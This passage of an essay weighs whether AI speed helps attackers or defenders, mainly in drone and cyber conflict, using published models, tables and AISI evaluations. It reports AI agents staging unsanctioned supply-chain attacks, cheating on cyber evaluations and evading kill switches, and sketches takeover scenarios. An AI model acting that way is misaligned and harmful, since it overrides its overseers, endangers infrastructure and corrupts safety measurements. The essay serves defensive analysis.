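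The owners could try to switch off their AI if it misbehaves. AI companies are already building emergency shutoffs, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Even a switch that works would weaken the defense if the owners used it during an attack. In the earlier example of 60 drones and four guns, going back from automatic approval to a single operator would raise the number of drones that get through from two or three to 36. An attacker could therefore plant false signs of sabotage in an AI that is working as intended, so that its owners turn it off.

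## Whether AI speed helps attackers or defenders more

Even if the defenders can trust their AI and it is as good as the attacker's, faster thinking may help one side more than the other. Military scholars call the relative ease of attack and defence the *offense-defense balance*. One way to measure it is to compare the cost of an attack with the cost of stopping it. If a defender must spend $3 million on interceptors, sensors and crews to stop $1 million worth of drones, the balance favours the attacker. Giving both sides the same AI could change that ratio.

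### Why attackers might gain more

An attacker chooses when and where to strike, while defenders have to be ready everywhere at all times. If 50 power stations each have a 99% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all 50 survive is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require a 99.9% chance for each station. An AI planner can also search for the station with the weakest guard and the night with the worst weather. Defenders can run the same search on themselves, but they then have to fix the weaknesses they find.

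Barten and Martin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay they wrote partly with AI, that an attacker defeats the whole defence if it can win in any one domain that is enough for a takeover, such as biological weapons. They call this the single domain theorem. It is true by definition, so the dispute is about which domains are enough. Destroying one of 50 power stations with drones isn't enough, because the other 49 keep running. To bring down a whole society with drones, an attacker would have to succeed in many places, so a defence that sometimes fails could still hold overall, though a country with perfect drone defences could still lose to a biological attack.

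Their more original argument is about law. A defensive AI has owners who are liable for what it does, so it has to obey the law, while a hostile AI can rob banks, take over other people's computers and blackmail officials. They describe five kinds of organisation that a defensive AI could work for. The last column applies their scheme to a workshop where people working for a hostile AI assemble drones:

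| Organisation | What the law lets it do | Against the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' own property and systems | Nothing, until a drone reaches a client |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers inside the country | Raid it, if there is evidence of a crime |
| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Bomb it if it is abroad, and risk a war |
| Security service | Act in secret, sometimes abroad | Sabotage it, with the same risk if someone finds out |
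| Government | Anything the constitution allows | Order any of these |

Obeying the law also has advantages. Barten and Martin note that a defensive AI may have legal access to money, staff and communication channels, and that the authorities and the public may cooperate with it. These advantages probably matter more in drone defence than in hacking, because radars, guns and factories need land, permits and workers. Barten and Martin rate today's balance in physical defence as "context dependent" and call all their ratings speculative.

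Defenders may also lose time working out who is attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because, in the scenario, it had already spread so widely.

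An exercise shows what people find difficult, not how a real attack would go. But real attackers can also be hard to identify. OpenAI, for example, didn't know at the time that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. A gun crew only has to know that a drone is hostile, but the attacker's identity matters a lot to a government that wants to prevent the next attack by destroying the drone factory, especially if the attacker copies another country's drones. An AI might trace the drones' parts within hours, but leaders would probably want much longer to check the evidence before they bombed anyone.

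### Byrnes's argument that good AIs may not be enough

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic. His *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs would fail to stop hostile ones in many scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with a broad range of human abilities.) His reasons are that attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the good AIs may lack resources. The defenders may also have to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI, instead of fighting it afterwards.

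He doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AIs that nobody can correct or switch off, or building a massive defence system after a first catastrophe. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these.

The argument is strongest for attacks that need few materials and succeed at once. Drones give the defenders a better chance, because an attacker has to buy motors, run factories and fly its weapons through the defenders' airspace, and the defenders could notice any of these steps. However, Byrnes's point about trust applies fully, since a loyal AI can't defend anyone if its owners don't allow it to act. Seth Herd, commenting under Barten and Martin's essay, thinks defences of this kind could work against an AI of roughly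 human ability but not against one that plans at a truly superhuman level, so they would provide months to years of safety.

### Why defenders might gain more

In *Swords and Shields*, Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, points out that most autonomous weapons so far have been defensive. Mines block roads and harbours, and automatic guns on ships shoot down approaching missiles. He suggests two reasons autonomy might continue to favour defenders.

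Machines easily fail in surroundings that differ from their training data, and the defenders control the surroundings. Russia sent an uncrewed combat vehicle, the Uran-9, to Syria, where it struggled to spot enemies more than 2 kilometres away and couldn't use its sensors or weapons while moving. Defenders could make things harder for attacking drones with smoke, nets, dummy transformers or repainted roofs. They can also train their own software on recordings of the hills and buildings around the site they are protecting. A superhuman attacker could learn a lot about the same place from satellite images, but the defenders can rearrange it the night before an attack.

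The other reason is cost. A weapon that guards one place can be cheap because it doesn't have to move, but only if the attacker has to come to it. A $150,000 turret like Sky Sentinel costs $3,000 per drone, plus ammunition, if it shoots down 50. If the attacker avoids it after losing four, it costs $37,500 per drone, plus ammunition.

Defenders' tasks also suit automation. Finding a drone, tracking it and aiming at it are short jobs that a crew repeats many times, and the crew soon learns whether a shot hit. Narrow AI is good at this kind of work. The attacker's drones can also use AI in flight, to navigate without radio or to dodge, but each drone must carry its own computer and power supply. An air-defense battery on the ground can connect dozens of sensors to a much larger computer. This gives the defenders an advantage until they run out of ammunition.

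Kallenborn adds that autonomous weapons may make wars easier to start because fewer people risk their lives fighting. A hostile AI that uses only machines has no soldiers to lose.

### What happens when both sides grow

AI could also help both sides find more targets, build more drones and discover more software flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of invasions and hacking and found that growth on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

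A small example with drones shows why. Imagine ten power stations, each with room for 100 drones to attack at once before they get in each other's way. Each interceptor stops one drone and can't reach another station. The defenders don't know which stations the attacker will choose, so they spread their interceptors evenly. If both sides have *x* drones, the attacker sends full groups of 100 at *x*/100 stations, and each station has *x*/10 interceptors. The number of drones that get through is

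(*x* / 100) × (100 − *x* / 10) = *x* − *x*² / 1,000.

| Drones on each side | Stations attacked | Interceptors at each station | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| 200 | 2 | 20 | 160 |
| 500 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| 800 | 8 | 80 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Doubling both sides from 100 drones to 200 helps the attacker, but doubling both from 500 to 1,000 makes the attack fail completely. When both forces are small, the attacker can concentrate on a few thinly guarded stations. This stops working once the forces are large enough for every station to have an interceptor for each drone the attacker can usefully send there.

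A larger attack also changes the cost ratio, because the defenders need fewer interceptors per drone. To be sure of stopping 100 drones, they need 100 interceptors at each of the ten stations, which is 1,000 in total, or ten per drone. They need the same 1,000 interceptors to stop 1,000 drones, or one per drone.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of hacking leads to the same formula. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds *x* of them at random, the attacker ends up with *x* − *x*²/1,000 flaws that the defenders haven't found. They also give the example of the Maginot Line, French fortifications that didn't extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany invaded through the gap in the Second World War. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed it.

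This result depends on both sides' forces growing together. If AI helps the attacker reach 1,000 drones while the defenders still have 500 interceptors, the attacker can send 100 drones at every station and get 500 through, twice as many as in the worst row of the table. Defenders who expect to be safe with 1,000 interceptors still have to survive until they have them.

### When drones would break the pattern

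The example depends on the limit of 100 drones per station. If the attacker could send any number at one station, 90% of its drones would get through no matter how large both sides became. Attacking in waves has a similar effect, because the attacker can send 100 drones at a station and then another 100 once the interceptors there are gone. The defenders can stop the second wave only if they have spares or can bring interceptors from elsewhere in time, so trucks and storage may matter as much as AI.

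Interceptors also miss. For missile attacks on a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe use the formula

hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*),

where *A* is the number of attacking missiles, *D* the number of defending ones, *P* the chance that a defending missile hits its target and *Q* the chance that a missile that gets through hits the ship. With two defending missiles for each attacking one and *P* at 90%, 1% get through. That is one missile out of 100, or 100 out of 10,000. As long as the ratio stays the same, growth always brings more hits, so they think missile defence probably favours the attacker at every scale.

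They consider it more plausible that defenders could fill the air around a target with drones, because drones can hover, coordinate closely and fight several attackers in turn, but they call this "plausible but far from certain". They also say their analysis is less directly relevant if guns are the main weapons.

The attacker could also switch to other targets. A country has far more than ten sites worth attacking, including bridges, waterworks and telephone exchanges. To guard 1,000 sites, the defenders in the example would need 100,000 interceptors. They could probably guard only the most important sites, and an AI planner would look for an unguarded site that many others depend on.

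Critics also question what the theory can predict. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence. It also argues that defences such as anti-missile systems can make war more likely, and that peace depends mainly on statecraft. In the example, an attacker that sees the defenders building towards 1,000 interceptors has a reason to strike while they have only 500.

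History doesn't show clearly whether AI speed would help attackers or defenders more. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes, citing a graph of war deaths with no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that war deaths don't measure the balance. Few people might die because attacking is so hard that nobody tries it, or because it is so easy that victims surrender at once.

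### Hiding and finding in recent wars

Real air wars have depended as much on finding the enemy as on numbers. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied the fighting in western Libya in 2019–2020, the Syrian civil war and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. They argue that since the 1960s, missiles have become so deadly that aircraft and air defences survive mainly by not being found. Israel lost 50 aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War.

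They conclude that drones did not end this contest. Drones were vulnerable to jamming and modern air defence, and they needed skilled crews and expensive support. The results in the three wars therefore depended a lot on whether the other side had good defences and could use them well. This is good evidence against the idea that drones automatically favour attackers, but it covers drones weighing over 600 kilograms, which are much harder to replace than a $2,000 drone.

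Erik Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones have changed war through their numbers. One model he uses is the salvo equation of the naval officer Wayne Hughes. In the equation's simplest form, a defence can stop a fixed number of weapons that arrive together, and the rest hit. A small improvement on either side therefore has a large effect when attack and defence are closely matched. If the limit is 80, then 80 drones do no damage, 100 drones score 20 hits and 120 drones score 40, so an attacker who sends 120 drones instead of 100 doubles the damage. If better software raises the limit from 80 to 100, the defenders halve the damage from 120 drones.

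The war in Ukraine supports parts of both accounts. It has partly been a contest of hiding and finding, in which Russia destroyed radars and altered the sound of its drones, while Ukraine turned to microphones, which don't give away their position. But Russia's jet-powered drones caused so much trouble in 2026 mainly because most interceptors were too slow to reach them. AI that was better at finding drones would have helped Ukraine against these drones only by giving slow interceptors more warning.

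Defenders might also lose some hiding places against a superhuman attacker. Calcara and colleagues recount that North Vietnam and Yugoslavia put early-warning radars in areas that the United States avoided bombing for political or diplomatic reasons. A hostile AI might have no such reasons to avoid those areas.

### What cyber conflict shows

In cyber conflict, attackers and defenders can both already use frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments from earlier writers for why hacking favours attackers and nine for why it favours defenders, then considered how AI might change each. He concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for one answer. Several items on his list have a counterpart in drone defence:

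| Argument on Lohn's list | Favours | Counterpart in drone defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers choose when to strike | Attackers | The same |
| Attackers need only one success | Attackers | Weaker, because one drone rarely does enough damage |
| Defence requires reliability | Attackers | An automatic gun must not shoot at airliners |
| Defence has systemic vulnerabilities | Attackers | Thousands of interceptors use the same software |
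| Attack takes time | Defenders | Drones have to be built and flown |
| Defenders determine the terrain | Defenders | They can put up nets and decoys, but slowly |
| Defence can be resilient | Defenders | Spare transformers, which take a long time to make |

AI weakens the argument that attacks take time much more in hacking than in drone warfare, because it can do in minutes what takes a human hacker days but can't make a drone fly ten times faster.

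### Organisations that are slow to patch

Defenders don't all benefit equally from AI. Lohn points out that small and medium-sized organisations can't afford large security teams or the best specialists. In the United States, state and local authorities run much of the critical infrastructure, and the number and variety of its systems make it hard to defend them all well.

A *patch*, a software update that removes a flaw, protects only those who install it. Say an attacker and a software company find the same flaw on the same day. The attacker needs 30 days to turn it into a working attack. The company needs 20 days to write and test a patch, and a small waterworks takes another 20 days to install it, so the waterworks is exposed for 10 days.

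Now AI makes the attacker and the company ten times faster. The attack is ready after 3 days and the patch after 2, but the waterworks still takes 20 days to install it, so it is exposed for 19 days, almost twice as long as before. A customer whose computers install patches within a few hours is still protected before the attack is ready.

Attackers can also target automatic updates. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker hides malicious code in software that many others install, so the automatic updates that deliver patches fastest also spread the attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen AI agents do this without being told to. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, it examined why another model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

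### Attack tests without defenders

AISI also measures how well AI can attack on purpose-built practice networks, called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the later results:

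| Model | Took over the company network | Completed the industrial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never, 16 of 32 steps on average | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

However, AISI states that these networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI says it can't tell from the scores whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

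AISI was already building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's list of posts as of late October 2026 mentions no results from such a test. It also mentions that AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

The ranges are good evidence that AI can carry out long attacks by itself once it is inside a weakly protected network. They show much less about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because they measured only the attacking side. A comparable drone test would let an AI plan a raid on a city whose radars and guns were switched off.

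### Measured gains for defenders

There is less evidence that AI speed helps defenders, but it comes from real systems. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to search for security faults in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise doesn't show how many faults the models missed.

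The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes similar trials in several departments. In one team, AI agents searched for faults and challenged each other's findings. One agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. But a member of staff still checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. If agents can search a system in an hour and a person needs three days to check the results, making the agents ten times faster saves less than an hour.

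CPO Magazine reports that Britain's intelligence agency GCHQ is developing a defence that uses teams of "red" and "blue" AI agents. The red agents would look for weaknesses at machine speed. The plan is still vague and has no results yet.

AI companies can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The number of serious flaws defenders fixed before attackers could find them would be a better measure of the initiative's success than the money. Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger, and point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. If a rival's model is just as good, the head start lasts only until attackers can use it.

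Attackers who depend on open-weight models get new hacking abilities later. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months earlier through most of 2025. Defenders with early access to the best closed model might therefore have about half a year before anyone could download an equally good one. This delay wouldn't apply to a hostile AI that is itself the leading model.

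The value of a head start depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, each side finds 300, and the defenders fix the ones they find. If both sides search at random, the defenders will fix about 30% of the flaws the attacker found, leaving it about 210 to use. If both sides use similar models and the defenders find 90% of the same flaws, the attacker is left with 30. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that searching with similar tools would favour the defender for this reason. They also cite an older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, in which case fixing flaws hardly slows attackers down.

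### What carries over to guns and interceptors

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so defenders can protect a million computers, or the software in their weapons, with one patch within hours. If the camera software in 6,000 interceptors loses track of dark targets, engineers can send them all a fix in an afternoon, provided the interceptors accept updates and nobody has tampered with them.

But if the interceptors are 100 km/h too slow, the defenders have to build 6,000 new ones. At 400 a month, roughly what Zelensky expected from one model in October 2026, that takes 15 months. Defenders with too few guns would also have to build more. Defensive successes in hacking are therefore good evidence of how AI could help with tracking, aiming and securing military networks, but poor evidence of how it could help when defenders need new engines, barrels or batteries.

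The same limit applies to the attacker's drones. A software update can give them a better route immediately, but it can't make a propeller-driven drone fly at 600 km/h. Attacks on software avoid this limit, so an AI attacker has a strong reason to hack the defenders' interceptors before trying to outnumber them.

### A test for who benefits

Speed helps most the side whose slowest step was thinking. To make this exact, let the attacker need *T*ₐ days of thinking and *P*ₐ days of physical work for each move, and let the defenders need *T*ᵈ and *P*ᵈ days for their answer. The defenders are late by

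(*T*ᵈ + *P*ᵈ) − (*T*ₐ + *P*ₐ) days.

If AI makes thinking *s* times faster on both sides, their delay shrinks by

(*T*ᵈ − *T*ₐ) × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

The defenders therefore catch up only if they had spent more time thinking than the attacker. For the waterworks, the attacker spent 30 days thinking and the software company 20, so making both think ten times faster lengthens the delay by 9 days, from 10 to 19.

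In a single engagement, AI speed favours the defenders. The attacker has done most of its thinking before the drone takes off, and AI can't shorten the flight much. The defenders have to make their decisions while the drone is in the air, so faster AI leaves them more time to shoot.

The result is less clear for new designs. If an attacker needs 30 days to design a new drone and 30 to build it, and defenders who start at the same time need 40 days to design a countermeasure and 50 to build it, the countermeasure arrives 30 days after the drone. AI that makes design ten times faster on both sides, but doesn't speed up building, cuts that delay to 21 days. But the attacker can then release a new drone every 33 days instead of every 60, so the first drone faces no countermeasure for 21 of the 33 days before the second appears, compared with 30 of 60 before.

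Speed also matters only to a side that is short of time. An attacker planning its first strike can take as long as it likes, provided nobody discovers the plan, so it gains more from better ideas than from faster ones. The defenders are short of time as soon as the attack begins, but people make some of their slowest decisions, as when ministers decide whom to blame. Faster AI doesn't speed up those decisions unless the defenders let it make them. The participants in Smith and colleagues' exercise wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis, which would let ministers do much of this thinking in advance.
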